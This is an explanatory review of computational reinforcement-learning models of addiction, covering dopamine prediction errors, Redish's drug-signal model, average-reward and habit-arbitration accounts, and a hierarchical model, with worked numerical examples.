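# Computational reinforcement-learning models of addiction

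## What a computational model of addiction has to explain

Addiction is a condition in which a person keeps taking a drug, or repeating another rewarding activity such as gambling, despite serious harm and often despite wanting to stop. Dependence on alcohol alone affects 2.6% of people aged 15 and over worldwide, according to *Bad habits–good goals?* (Giannone, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2024). Computational models describe addiction in equations. Most of them come from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies how an agent (an animal, a person or a program) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. A modeller starts with a learning system that works well in ordinary life, changes one part of it, and checks whether the altered system behaves as addicted people do.

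### What addiction looks like

Early drug use is usually pleasant, or at least a relief. According to *Learning Mechanisms in Alcohol Use Disorders* (Heinz, Icoez and colleagues, 2026), alcohol offers both pleasure and relief, because it stimulates the release of endorphins and dopamine and can also reduce anxiety. Psychologists call the second effect negative reinforcement, meaning that an action becomes more likely because it removes something unpleasant.

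In some people, use then escalates. *Therapeutic Potential of Psychedelic Compounds for Substance Use Disorders* summarises the DSM-5 criteria for a substance use disorder, which include taking more than intended, failing to cut down, needing more of the drug for the same effect, and having withdrawal symptoms after stopping.

People also keep using a drug when the consequences for them are severe. But Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, points out that they buy less of it as its price rises, though they cut back less than one would expect, which economists call inelastic demand. A model in which people always choose the drug, whatever its price, would therefore be wrong. Inelastic demand cannot serve as a definition of addiction, because demand for oxygen is inelastic too.

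Craving often begins with a cue. One patient told Heinz and colleagues how an evening alone with unpaid bills and a beer advertisement on television ended in a walk to the nearest petrol station for liquor. The next morning the patient felt horrible and had a strong urge to go on drinking. *Neurocircuitry of Reward and Addiction* notes that such cues can set off a relapse even after many years of abstinence. But people also crave without relapsing and relapse without craving, so a model cannot treat craving as the cause of every relapse.

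Finally, most people who try a drug never become addicted to it. Laboratory rats also differ in this way. Redish describes experiments in which most animals stop working for a drug once it becomes hard to obtain, while a small proportion continue. Gambling addiction involves no drug, so it is hard to explain with a theory that depends entirely on pharmacology.

### Values and choices

A reinforcement-learning model divides the world into states, the situations an agent can be in. In each state, the agent can take certain actions. An action may bring a reward, r, and usually leads to another state. For a rat in a test chamber, "lever available" is a state, and pressing the lever is an action that leads to a state in which food arrives.

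The agent's problem is that the best action now may pay off only later. It therefore learns a value for each state, the total reward it can expect from that state onward, with later reward counted for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here r₁ is the reward on the next step, r₂ the reward on the step after that, and E stands for the average over what might happen. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9 each further step of delay takes a tenth off what a reward is worth. (People and other animals in fact discount along a differently shaped curve.)

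Values become behaviour through a choice rule. The agent in Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, chooses in proportion to the values of the states its actions lead to. If one action leads to a state worth 3 and the other to a state worth 1, it takes the first on 75% of occasions. Researchers who fit models to people's choices more often use the softmax rule, in which the probability of an action a is

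P(a) = exp(βV(a)) / Σ exp(βV(b))

where V(a) is the value of taking that action and the sum runs over every action b on offer. The parameter β sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the agent picks at random; at β = 1 it takes the better of the same two actions 88% of the time. Under either rule a high value makes an action likely without making it certain, and a better alternative can still draw the agent away. This suits the evidence on drug prices.

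### Learning from prediction errors

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced temporal-difference learning, the standard method for acquiring these values, in the 1980s. After each step the agent compares what it got with what it had predicted. The difference is the prediction error, δ:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state the agent has just left. The other two terms are the reward it received and the discounted value of the new state, s′. The agent then moves the old value part of the way towards the new evidence:

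V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the prediction error δ is added to the value estimate. Redish illustrates the error with a soda machine. If the machine drops two cans for the price of one, δ is positive and you become more likely to use it again. If it keeps your money and gives you nothing, δ is negative. If it delivers the one can you paid for, δ is zero and you learn nothing, even though you enjoy the drink, so prediction error is not the same as pleasure.

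The method is useful because, over repeated trials, the error moves from the reward back to the earlier cue that predicts it. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* (Liebenow, Jones and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a bell that precedes a reward. In a smaller version that can be worked by hand, a bell rings at an unpredictable moment, a pause follows, and then a drop of juice worth 1 arrives. Here α = 0.5, γ = 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, and all values start at zero.

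| Trial | δ when the bell rings | δ when the pause begins | δ when the juice arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

On the first trial the juice is unexpected, and the error of 1 raises the value of the pause to 0.5. On the second trial the move from bell to pause therefore produces a positive error, which raises the value of the bell. By the tenth trial the agent predicts the juice almost perfectly, so the error when it arrives is almost zero. The error at the bell remains, because nothing predicts when the bell will ring. If the experimenter now withholds the juice, the error δ at the moment it was due is about −1.

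Learning stops once the prediction error at the reward is zero. If the experimenter then turns on a light together with the bell and gives the same juice, the agent learns nothing about the light, because the bell already predicts the reward. Animals show the same effect, which psychologists call blocking.

### The dopamine hypothesis

Dopamine is a chemical messenger that midbrain neurons release in many other brain regions, including the striatum, which helps to select actions. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) compared temporal-difference learning with recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired the burst when the light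 came on instead of after the juice. If the juice failed to arrive, firing fell well below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. These responses match the pattern in the table, and the paper proposed that brief changes in dopamine firing carry δ. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons responded in these ways.

Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, count this finding among the most replicated in neuroscience, and later experiments added causal evidence. Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons in rats during a blocking experiment, and the animals learned about a cue they would otherwise have ignored. Other researchers briefly silenced the neurons, which produced the effects of a negative prediction error.

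Other results fit the temporal-difference account less well. Dopamine in part of the striatum rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects. Some dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal worth, and dopamine also supports learning without any reward. Dudhabhate and Costa expect researchers either to improve the account substantially or to abandon it. Addiction models depend most on the claim that a burst of dopamine strengthens whatever led up to it, which the stimulation experiments directly support. The narrower claim that the signal concerns only value is harder to reconcile with the evidence.

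Punishment is another difficulty. Liebenow and colleagues argue that because dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest, a pause in firing leaves little room to distinguish a mild loss from a terrible one. Continued use despite harm is one of the main things a model of addiction has to explain, and a single dopamine error signal may explain it poorly.

All addictive drugs raise dopamine in the regions these neurons supply, and *The Mechanistic Classification of Addictive Drugs* treats this as their defining common feature. If dopamine carries the prediction error, a drug can send the learning system a "better than expected" signal regardless of the actual outcome, which is why so many modellers started with this idea.

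### Planning, habit and compulsion

The agent in the bell example stores a single number for each state, with no record of what the reward was or how one event leads to another. This is model-free control, which means choosing actions by stored values learned from past reward, without representing what an action leads to. Model-based control means working out the consequences of actions from a learned model of the environment.

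*Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives the example of driving home from work shortly after moving house. A driver who is paying attention consults a mental map and plans a new route, but the same driver, deep in conversation, may take the old turning. Years of arriving home have given that turning a high stored value, which changes only through the experience of ending up at the wrong house, not through knowing about the move. Planning adapts immediately but takes time and effort, while stored values are quick to use but slow to change. The process that decides how much control each system has is called arbitration. Planning and the use of stored values are probably two ends of a spectrum, as *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) suggests.

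Animal psychologists had earlier made a similar distinction using a behavioural test called outcome devaluation. A rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food unappealing, for instance by injecting the rat with lithium chloride after it has eaten some, so that it feels ill. Later the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food. If food still arrived, the rat could learn afresh from each unpleasant pellet, and even a purely stored value would fall. Without food, only a rat that connects the lever with the food, and the food with feeling ill, has a reason to press less than it would if the food had not been devalued.

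If pressing drops after the outcome is devalued, the action was goal-directed, meaning that it depended on knowledge of the outcome and its current worth. A habit is a response that a stimulus or context triggers even after the outcome has lost its worth. In the classic experiments, rats with a few days of training pressed much less after devaluation, while rats with long training kept pressing. Daw and colleagues later identified goal-directed action with model-based control and habit with model-free control, and most addiction models do the same. The effect of long training is not entirely dependable, and Giannone and colleagues cite failures to reproduce it in people and, more recently, in animals. They add that the reward schedule also matters, with habits forming more readily when a press is rewarded only after a variable time has passed than when reward depends on the number of presses.

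Compulsion differs from habit, though the two are easy to confuse. Compulsive use is drug use that continues despite punishment or serious harm, and researchers test for it in animals by pairing the drug with a foot shock or adding bitter quinine to the drink. Devaluation makes the outcome itself less valuable, whereas punishment leaves the drug as attractive as before but adds an unpleasant consequence. A rat might put up with the shock because it wants the cocaine, in which case its behaviour would be both compulsive and goal-directed. A habit also need not be compulsive. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, give the example of unlocking one's phone for no particular purpose, which is an everyday habit but not compulsive in this sense. Giannone and colleagues report that measures of habit and compulsion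 do not correlate reliably. Heinz, Gutwinski and colleagues (2024), in *Does compulsion explain addiction?*, argue that a definition of compulsion taken mainly from animal experiments misses much of what clinicians see in patients.

### Where the rival accounts place the fault

Each account of addiction places the fault in a different part of this system. In Redish's 2004 model, the drug adds a positive error to δ that learning never cancels, so the value of drug taking keeps rising. Habit theorists argue that arbitration shifts control from planning to stored responses, so people keep using the drug even when they no longer want its results. Opponents of this view, including Hogarth, argue that addicted people plan their drug use and that the planning itself works. On this account, the inputs to the plan are faulty. For example, a person may value the drug too highly or hold a false belief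 about its risks.

Homeostatic models concern the reward r. The body keeps an internal variable near a preferred level, called a setpoint, and a drug is rewarding when it brings the variable closer to that level. Repeated use can move the setpoint, a process called allostasis, until the person needs the drug to feel normal. Incentive-sensitization theory, which *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* defends, concerns cues. In this theory, drugs sensitise the dopamine system, and cues acquire exaggerated incentive salience, a motivational pull or "wanting" that can grow while pleasure does not.

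Work on delay discounting explains addiction by a low γ. If later consequences count for very little, a drug with quick rewards and slow harms seems worth taking. Latent-cause models focus instead on how the agent infers its states. A latent cause is a hidden situation that an agent infers to explain which cues and outcomes go together. *Using computational models of learning to advance cognitive behavioral therapy* (Berwian, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2025) uses the idea to explain why fears return after successful treatment. The same reasoning applies to relapse. Someone who learns in a clinic that the old cues lead to nothing may learn this only about the clinic, so the old values return when the person goes back to the old surroundings.

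These accounts are not all mutually exclusive. Redish came to see them as different ways one decision-making system can fail, with different failures occurring in different people. If so, two patients with the same diagnosis may need different treatments, and a clinician could not tell which treatment each one needs from their history of drug use alone.

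## Drugs as a prediction error that learning cannot cancel

In 2004 the neuroscientist Redish turned the dopamine hypothesis into a model of addiction by adding one term to the prediction error, δ. An ordinary reward stops producing an error once the agent predicts it perfectly. Cocaine raises dopamine however well the user predicted the dose, because it blocks reuptake, the process by which neurons clear away the dopamine they release. If dopamine carries δ, then each dose must produce a non-compensable signal, a positive error that learning cannot remove.

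### The altered error

The model replaces the ordinary error with

δ = max( γᵈ[R + V(s′)] − V(s) + D, D )

R is the part of the drug's effect that works like any other reward, and it accounts for the appeal of the early doses. V(s) and V(s′) are the values of the old and new states, as before. The agent may wait in a state before anything happens, so the model discounts by γᵈ, where d is the length of the wait. D is the size of the dopamine surge the drug causes chemically.

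The operator max takes the larger of the two quantities in the brackets. The first is the ordinary prediction error plus D, and the second is D alone, so δ can never fall below D. The agent learns from the full prediction error plus D when the drug turns out better than predicted, but when it turns out worse, the operator discards the negative error and the agent learns from D only.

Suppose that R = 1 and D = 0.025, the values in Redish's main choice simulation, and that the learning rate is 0.1, with no discounting and nothing of value after the dose. The first dose gives δ = 1.025 and raises the value of drug taking from 0 to 0.1025. For 36 doses the drug behaves almost exactly like an ordinary reward, and its value climbs to about 1. From then on the ordinary error is negative, so the maximum operator sets δ to 0.025. Every further dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value, which grows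 without limit.

| Doses taken | Value of an ordinary reward of 1 | Value of the drug without the maximum operator | Value of the drug under the full equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 1.162 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 2.162 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.025 | 3.412 |

Without the maximum operator, the value settles at 1.025, where the disappointment, 1 − 1.025, cancels D and learning stops. The drug would be an ordinary reward with a 2.5% bonus. Dezfouli, Piray and colleagues (2009), in *A Neurocomputational Model for Cocaine Addiction*, note that such an agent would behave the same after long use as after short use, because the drug's value becomes stable within a few learning steps. The endless growth therefore comes from the operator, so the fault in this model lies in the rule for updating values, not in the size of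 the reward. A later model by Peter Dayan adds D without the operator. According to Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2012), in *Understanding Addiction as a Pathological State of Multiple Decision Making Processes*, its estimate of the drug's value does settle, at R + V(s′) + D without discounting.

The equation has a small flaw. In *Reward prediction-errors weighted by cue salience produces addictive behaviors in simulations*, Kalhan, Garrido and colleagues (2023) point out that it does not turn back into ordinary temporal-difference learning when D = 0, although Redish states that it does. With D = 0, the operator takes the larger of the ordinary error and zero, so δ cannot be negative. The agent could therefore never learn that a meal was worse than expected, and the value of a drug cue would not fall if the drug stopped coming. Their paper, which Redish co-authored, fixes this by using the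 operator only when a drug is present and the ordinary error otherwise.

### Choice and price in the simulations

Redish simulated an agent choosing between two paths, one leading to a drug and the other to a rival reward worth between 0 and 3. The agent chose each path with probability proportional to its value. Both between the 250th and 500th actions and between the 750th and 1,000th, it took the drug less often when the rival reward was larger. But against the same rival, it took the drug more often in the later period. The table suggests how large this change can be. Against a rival worth 3, an agent that chooses in proportion to value picks the drug 25% of the time when the drug is worth 1, and 53% of the time after 1,000 doses.

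A second simulation attached a cost to each choice and counted how many choices the agent made in a session of fixed length. As the cost rose, the number of choices, as a fraction of the number at zero cost, fell with a slope of −1.5 for natural rewards and −0.8 for the drug. A cost of 0.2 would therefore remove about 30% of choices for a natural reward but only about 16% for the drug. Because the drug's value keeps rising while the cost stays the same, the cost has less and less effect on the agent's choices.

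This agent resembles a drug user in some important ways. Its early use looks like the pursuit of any good reward, because R is forty times the size of D. Addiction then develops gradually, even if the drug's effect on dopamine stays the same with repeated use. The agent also never becomes indifferent to alternatives. Some treatment programmes give patients vouchers for staying off cocaine, which in the model raises the value of the alternative. Redish suggests that this is why vouchers help, and that the drug's accumulated value is why they do not help everyone. Vouchers should work best early, before that value has risen far.

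### What the model predicts

The boldest prediction is that drugs should not show blocking. With cocaine, δ cannot drop below D, so a light that joins a tone should gain value even though the tone already predicts the drug. Redish expected other drugs that raise dopamine to escape blocking too. (The results in animals turned out to be mixed.)

The model also predicts that dopamine will rise twice in an experienced drug user, once at the cue and once at the dose. The ordinary part of the error should move to the cue, as it does with juice, but D should remain at the moment of the dose. Phillips and colleagues had already recorded both rises in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the striatum, in rats trained with cocaine. Redish counted this as support for the model, but it is fairly weak support, since cocaine would raise dopamine there whether or not the animal learned anything from the rise.

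Finally, Redish's model predicts that demand for a drug will become less elastic as a user gains experience with it, while demand for natural rewards will not. Redish offered this prediction as a way to test the model against an older theory from economics.

### The contrast with rational addiction

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, argued that even strong addictions usually follow from a consistent plan to maximize lifetime satisfaction. In their model, a person's satisfaction at any moment depends on current use of the addictive good, consumption of everything else, and a stock of past use, which grows with each dose and wears off with time. If the good is harmful, a larger stock makes the person worse off, but it can also make the next dose more desirable. The person foresees these effects and treats the future harm as part of the full price of a dose. Addiction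 is possible when past use raises the desire for the next dose by more than it raises that full price.

The theory produces some recognisable behaviour without assuming any fault in the person's learning. The stock of past use can have a tipping point, below which use falls to zero and above which it rises to a high, steady level. A temporary stress can push someone past that point, as in Becker and Murphy's example of a soldier who starts using heroin in Vietnam and is still addicted after coming home. In their account, such a person may be unhappy but would be more so if prevented from using.

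The agent in Redish's model has no such defence. It ends up choosing a smaller reward over larger ones, because D has raised the drug's stored value above any reward the drug delivers. In Becker and Murphy's equations for rational addiction, a permanent price rise may have only a small effect on demand at first, but the effect grows as the stock of past use runs down. In the long run it tends to be larger for more addictive goods. The two theories therefore differ more than Redish suggested when he took rational addiction to predict that demand for drugs would be about as elastic as demand for natural rewards.

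Figures for cigarettes fit the economists' account reasonably well. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimated that a permanent price rise of 10% cuts smoking by 4% in the short run and 7.5% in the long run. A one-period rise also cut smoking in the period before it by about 0.7%, which suggests that some smokers anticipated it. An agent with only stored values could not respond before the rise, because those values change only through experience.

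But these are totals for a whole population, and they combine people who smoked less, people who quit and people who never started. Becker and Murphy allow that total demand could respond strongly to price while the most addicted people respond little. They cite contrary evidence that higher liquor taxes reduce deaths from cirrhosis, a disease of heavy drinkers, but add that the taxes may work by keeping people from becoming heavy drinkers. Redish's prediction is about how one user changes over time, so population totals cannot confirm or refute it.

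### Can the value grow for ever?

Redish thought it highly unlikely that a drug's value increases without bound, because the brain adapts to repeated doses in ways that probably limit their effect. In the 2021 chapter, Redish mentions that the brain may rescale its values to fit a fixed range. The drug's value would then stay finite, and all other values would shrink towards zero.

In the 2004 paper, Redish used a different remedy. Every R and every D was multiplied by 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of doses so far, so that dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose. This kept all values finite, and the simulated behaviour was similar. The worked example shows how the behaviour can persist. With the factor included, the value of the drug levels off at about 1.0, no higher than that of an ordinary reward at the start. After 100 doses, however, a natural reward of 1 is worth only 0.37,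 provided the agent uses the ordinary error for natural rewards and so can learn that they have shrunk. The maximum operator prevents the drug's value from declining in the same way.

Dezfouli and colleagues objected that this factor kept the numbers finite but had no clear use in a decision-making system. They also wanted to explain why people addicted to cocaine lose interest in other rewards, which the basic 2004 model does not account for because it leaves choices among natural rewards unchanged.

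### A standard of comparison that rises with use

Their own model starts from average-reward learning, a form of reinforcement learning that does not multiply later rewards by a discount factor. The agent keeps a running average of the reward it gets per step, R̄, and measures each outcome against it:

δ = r + V(s′) − Q(s, a) − R̄

Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, and it replaces V(s). Subtracting R̄, the average reward per step, accounts for the reward an agent misses by waiting. An agent that averages 3 units of reward per step gives up 3 units for each step it waits. Nathaniel Daw had proposed that the slow background level of dopamine represents R̄, while brief bursts represent δ.

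Dezfouli and colleagues call the standard of comparison the basal reward level, ρ. In a healthy agent it equals R̄. Drug use adds a distortion, κ:

ρ = R̄ + κ

Each dose moves κ a small step towards a maximum, and each natural reward moves it a small step back towards zero. The reason for including it came from experiments by Ahmed and Koob, who found that the brain's threshold for responding to reward rose progressively in rats with extended access to cocaine but did not change in rats with limited access. For a dose of the drug, the error becomes

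δ = max( r + V(s′) − Q(s, a) + D, D ) − ρ

The equation keeps the maximum operator but subtracts ρ outside it. The lowest possible error is now D − ρ, so δ can reach zero once the basal level ρ has risen to at least D.

The basal level, ρ, rises at two speeds. R̄ includes the drug's effects, D among them, and catches up with them over hundreds of doses. The drug is then no better than average, and its value levels off. κ changes less than a tenth as fast, but it eventually raises ρ above what the drug supplies. δ then turns negative and the drug's value falls from its peak, though it stays high enough to produce compulsive use. In one simulation, the agent could freeze, for a small penalty of 2, or press a lever, receive a shock with a penalty of 200, and then get cocaine. The shock deterred the agent from pressing at first but not after prolonged use. When the lever delivered a natural reward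 instead, the shock always deterred it.

This result requires a large D. Dezfouli and colleagues set D at 15 and the ordinary cocaine reward at 2, whereas Redish set D at a fortieth of R. In Redish's 2004 model, any D above zero will outweigh a fixed penalty after enough doses. In the later model, the drug's value has a ceiling that depends on D and r, and if both are small the agent never becomes compulsive.

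The agent values natural rewards less because it judges them against the same raised standard. With the paper's settings, κ reaches about 0.5 after 1,000 doses and 0.9 after 2,000, and is subtracted from a natural reward worth 5. Recovery is slow, as halving κ would take roughly 2,300 natural rewards without any drug. Dezfouli and colleagues connect the reduced value of natural rewards to studies in which people addicted to cocaine showed weaker brain responses to erotic images and less sensitivity to money. A higher ρ also increases the penalty for waiting, so the agent increasingly takes a small reward now over a larger one later.

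Blocking also returns in this model. After long training with a tone and cocaine, the basal level has risen enough to offset the drug's effect and the prediction error δ is close to zero, so a light added to the tone gains little or no value. A simulated agent trained in this way showed no tendency to press a lever that turned on the light. Dezfouli and colleagues already knew of a rat experiment with this result, so the agreement is weaker evidence for the model than a successful prediction would be. The model makes a more specific prediction, that blocking by a drug cue takes time to develop. In an animal new to cocaine, δ would still be positive and the added light should gain some value.

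Because the model keeps the maximum operator, it predicts, as Redish's equation does, that a shock after the drug has no effect on the value of taking it. The agent weighs a shock that comes before the drug against the drug itself, but a later shock makes V(s′) so low that the maximum is D, whatever the value of the first expression. The agent should therefore keep pressing the lever even after little experience with cocaine, however severe the later shock. Much of the harm that drugs do comes afterwards, so this prediction would explain a great deal if it were true, but Dezfouli and colleagues doubt it. They suggest replacing the operator with a softer kind of averaging, or supposing that punishment affects the drug's value through a pathway other than dopamine.

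## Compulsion as a loss of planned control to habit

In Redish's model, and in the one that Dezfouli and colleagues built from it, a single set of stored values produces every choice, so a person who keeps taking a drug must value it highly. But some people take the next dose even though they think it is a mistake. Habit theory can explain this conflict because it distinguishes goal-directed behaviour from habitual behaviour. Drug seeking starts as goal-directed action, but once it has become a habit, the person's opinion of the drug has little influence on it.

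### From ventral to dorsal striatum

In *Drug Addiction*, Everitt and Robbins (2016) review the evidence for a version of this theory that they first proposed in 2005. They link the change from planned to habitual drug seeking to a change in which part of the striatum controls behaviour. Early on, drug cues act through the nucleus accumbens, in the ventral (lower) striatum. Planned drug seeking depends on the dorsomedial striatum, the inner part of the upper striatum, which works with the prefrontal cortex. After long use, control passes to the dorsolateral striatum, the outer part of the upper striatum, which supports habits.

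Experiments on rats working for cocaine fit this sequence. Blocking dopamine receptors in the dorsomedial striatum impaired cocaine seeking while the rats were still learning it, but not after extended training. Blocking the receptors in the dorsolateral striatum impaired it only after extended training. Other researchers found that switching off the dorsolateral striatum in well-trained rats made their cocaine seeking sensitive to devaluation again, which suggests that the rats could still plan after the habit had formed.

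The theory also requires a route by which the ventral striatum could train the dorsal striatum. Anatomists have found such a route, called the "dopamine spirals". Each region of the striatum sends signals to midbrain dopamine neurons, and some of these neurons send signals to the next, more dorsal region. Belin and Everitt tested this route in rats by damaging the nucleus accumbens on one side of the brain and blocking dopamine receptors in the dorsolateral striatum on the other, so that neither side had a complete pathway. Rats with a well-established cocaine-seeking response then sought the drug less, while rats that had just learned the response were unaffected.

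*Neural and psychological mechanisms underlying compulsive drug seeking habits and drug memories* argues that conditions outside the laboratory strengthen drug-seeking habits, because seeking a drug there does not reliably lead to taking it. On this view, craving is often an explanation that people construct afterwards for drug seeking they had already begun.

Everitt and Robbins do not think that habit alone produces compulsion. An ordinary habit should weaken when it leads to punishment. *Pathways to the persistence of drug use despite its adverse consequences* identifies the extra assumption the theory needs, that drug habits have become cut off from the learning that would normally update them. A computational model has to explain how that could happen and why the habit controls behavior even when it conflicts with the person's plan.

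### Arbitration by uncertainty

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) give the standard account of how the brain chooses between planning and habit. Their account does not involve drugs. They propose that when the two systems' estimates of an action's value differ, an animal should trust the estimate with the smaller expected error.

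In their model, a rat presses a lever and then goes to a food tray. The model-based and model-free systems each produce a range of plausible values for an action instead of a single number. The average of the range is the system's estimate, Q, and the spread, measured as a variance, is its uncertainty. For each action, the agent uses

Q = Q(planned) if Var(planned) < Var(stored), and Q(stored) otherwise

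Suppose the food has just lost its value. The planner estimates the value of pressing the lever at 0.1, with a variance of 0.02, while the stored value is 0.9, with a variance of 0.01. The agent uses the stored value and presses the lever, because the rule favours the more certain estimate regardless of which is higher. If the variances were swapped, the agent would follow the planner.

Early in training, the planner's estimates are more certain because it uses experience more efficiently. Once it has learned that the tray contains food and that pressing the lever fills the tray, it can combine the two facts immediately. In the model-free system, value has to move back from the food to the lever over repeated trials, as it did from the juice to the bell.

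With long training, the advantage can reverse. Both systems give less weight to old experience because the task may change, so their estimates never become completely certain. But the planner's estimates have an additional source of error. Searching every possible consequence takes too much time and memory, so the planner takes shortcuts, and each step of the search adds noise. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and the noise over those steps eventually makes the planner's estimate less certain than the stored value. Going to the tray is only one step from the food, and the planner keeps control. It also keeps control when there are two actions and two foods to learn about, because the rat then has less experience of each.

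These results match the main findings from rats trained with food, although Daw and colleagues consider the evidence about the food tray less persuasive. Drug seeking resembles lever pressing in some ways, since it is a long sequence of actions that a person may repeat thousands of times. But the theory predicts that unexpected changes will favour planning over habit, and buying an illegal drug may involve new dealers, prices and risks. Repetition alone may therefore not make all drug seeking habitual.

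### How a drug could tilt the balance

In this account, relying on habit is a sensible way to save effort, and both systems pursue the same ends. To explain addiction, something has to go wrong. Many later models combine the two estimates instead of choosing one. Xia and Zhang (2026), in *Computational Mechanisms of the Dual-System Imbalance between Goal-Directed and Habitual Control*, give the usual formula:

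Q(net) = w × Q(planned) + (1 − w) × Q(stored)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, is the planner's share of control. If a person has learned that a drug now does more harm than good, the planner might value the next dose at −5, while the stored value is still +5 from earlier experience. Staying sober is worth 0. With w = 0.7, the dose's net value is −3.5 + 1.5 = −2, so abstaining is the better choice.

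A drug could reverse this by inflating the stored value. If extra dopamine raises it to 20, the net value becomes −3.5 + 6 = 2.5 and taking the drug looks better, even though the planner is healthy and has its normal share of control. Simon and Daw, in *Dual-System Learning Models and Drugs of Abuse*, explain that researchers often expect drugs to act on the habit system because dopamine, temporal-difference learning and habit are closely linked. Arbitration by uncertainty might not correct the error, because if a drug adds about the same amount of dopamine each time, the stored value will be too high but consistent, and the habit system's uncertainty can stay low.

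Another possibility is that the planner is damaged, or that planning now takes too much effort. In the model of Daw and colleagues, a noisier planner gives less certain estimates and loses control sooner. If w falls to 0.3 in the example, the net value becomes −1.5 + 3.5 = 2, with no change in the stored value. There is some evidence for a weakened planner. Everitt and Robbins describe an analysis of 16 brain-imaging studies, covering 494 people dependent on stimulants and 428 controls, which found less grey matter in several regions of the dependent group's brains, including parts of the prefrontal cortex. These differences might have existed before the drug use. Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from rats that kept seeking cocaine despite foot shocks. When they stimulated the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, the animals sought cocaine less. When they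 inhibited the same region in rats that had stopped seeking cocaine, those rats started again. Daw and colleagues had already included this region in the planning system, because rats with damage there ignore devaluation even after moderate training.

Finally, both systems might work normally while the arbitrator assigns control badly. *Defending and defining compulsive behaviour in addiction* describes arbitration as an executive function that allocates control to one of the systems. If the arbitrator set the planner's weight, w, at 0.3 when it should have been 0.7, the net value would again be 2, the same as with the damaged planner. The person's choices in this situation would therefore not show which fault was responsible.

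Xia and Zhang conclude that arbitration models have not settled whether the imbalance comes from weak planning or strong habits. Rats that received repeated amphetamine quickly formed habits when they later worked for sucrose, which counts against inflated drug values as the whole explanation. An inflated value for amphetamine cannot explain a habit for sucrose, so the drug must have changed something more general, such as habit learning itself or the balance of control between planning and habit.

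### A hierarchy that adds the drug signal at every level

In experiments, people with addictions have responded strongly for a drug while reporting that they do not value it much. In *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit*, Keramati and Gutkin (2013) call this the "self-described mistake" and explain it by supposing that the brain values the same behaviour at several levels of detail.

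In the model's example of making tea, "brew tea" is a single option at the top level. The next level down divides it into boiling water and putting tea in the pot, and the bottom level is a series of movements. The model places the abstract levels in the ventral striatum and the detailed ones in the dorsal striatum, with the dopamine spirals connecting them. Because a whole plan counts as one step at the top, that level learns the plan's value quickly. The lower levels can then use that value to learn faster than they would if their own values had to move back through every small action.

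If n is the number of a level, counting upward from the most detailed, the prediction error is

δₙ = rₙ + (Qₙ₊₁ − rₙ₊₁) − Qₙ + d

Qₙ is the level's own value for the action, and Qₙ₊₁ is the value one level up. Qₙ₊₁ already includes the reward, so the equation subtracts rₙ₊₁ to avoid counting it twice. The last term, d, equals Redish's dopamine surge, D, for a drug and 0 for a natural reward. A level uses the value from the level above only on the last small action of an option; on earlier actions, each level learns independently.

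Learning stops when δₙ reaches zero. If the reward is the same at both levels, that happens when

Qₙ = Qₙ₊₁ + d

For food, D is zero and every level learns the same value. For a drug, each level's value settles at D more than the value of the level above it. Unlike in Redish's model, learning can therefore compensate for the drug signal at every level, and the values stay finite. The fault in this model is the difference in value between levels.

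Keramati and Gutkin (2012), in *Drug-dominated dopamine circuits spiral addicts down to a cognitive/behavioral conflict*, simulated the model with a reward of 10, a D of 2 and, after 150 trials, a punishment of 16, which brings the true total to −6. In a hierarchy of five levels, with D added to the error at each one, the drug's values would settle at −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 from top to bottom. The drug's value is therefore correctly negative at the abstract top level but still positive at the level closest to movement. A natural reward with the same punishment would be worth −6 at every level, so this conflict would not arise.

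This produces compulsive use only if the lower levels are in control. Keramati and Gutkin adapt arbitration by uncertainty so that the abstract levels control behaviour at first and the detailed levels take over as they become more certain. Punishment early in drug use therefore works, because the top level quickly learns to avoid the drug and the person stops before a strong low-level preference can form. The same punishment after years of use may come too late. This prediction matches the animal evidence better than the earlier models, whose maximum operator cancels any later punishment.

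The model also reproduces a pattern in dopamine recordings. Willuhn and colleagues measured dopamine release in rats over three weeks of cocaine use. A drug cue triggered release in the ventral striatum early on but in the dorsolateral striatum only later, and damage to the ventral striatum on the same side prevented the later response. In the model, the upper levels learn first and the lower levels depend on them. Keramati and Gutkin knew of this result when they built the model, but they also predicted an effect of punishment. If experimenters began to follow cocaine with a strong punishment after long training, the cue should soon push dopamine below its resting level in the ventral striatum but not in the dorsolateral striatum. The prediction assumes that dopamine signals represent punishment as negative reward, which some researchers dispute.

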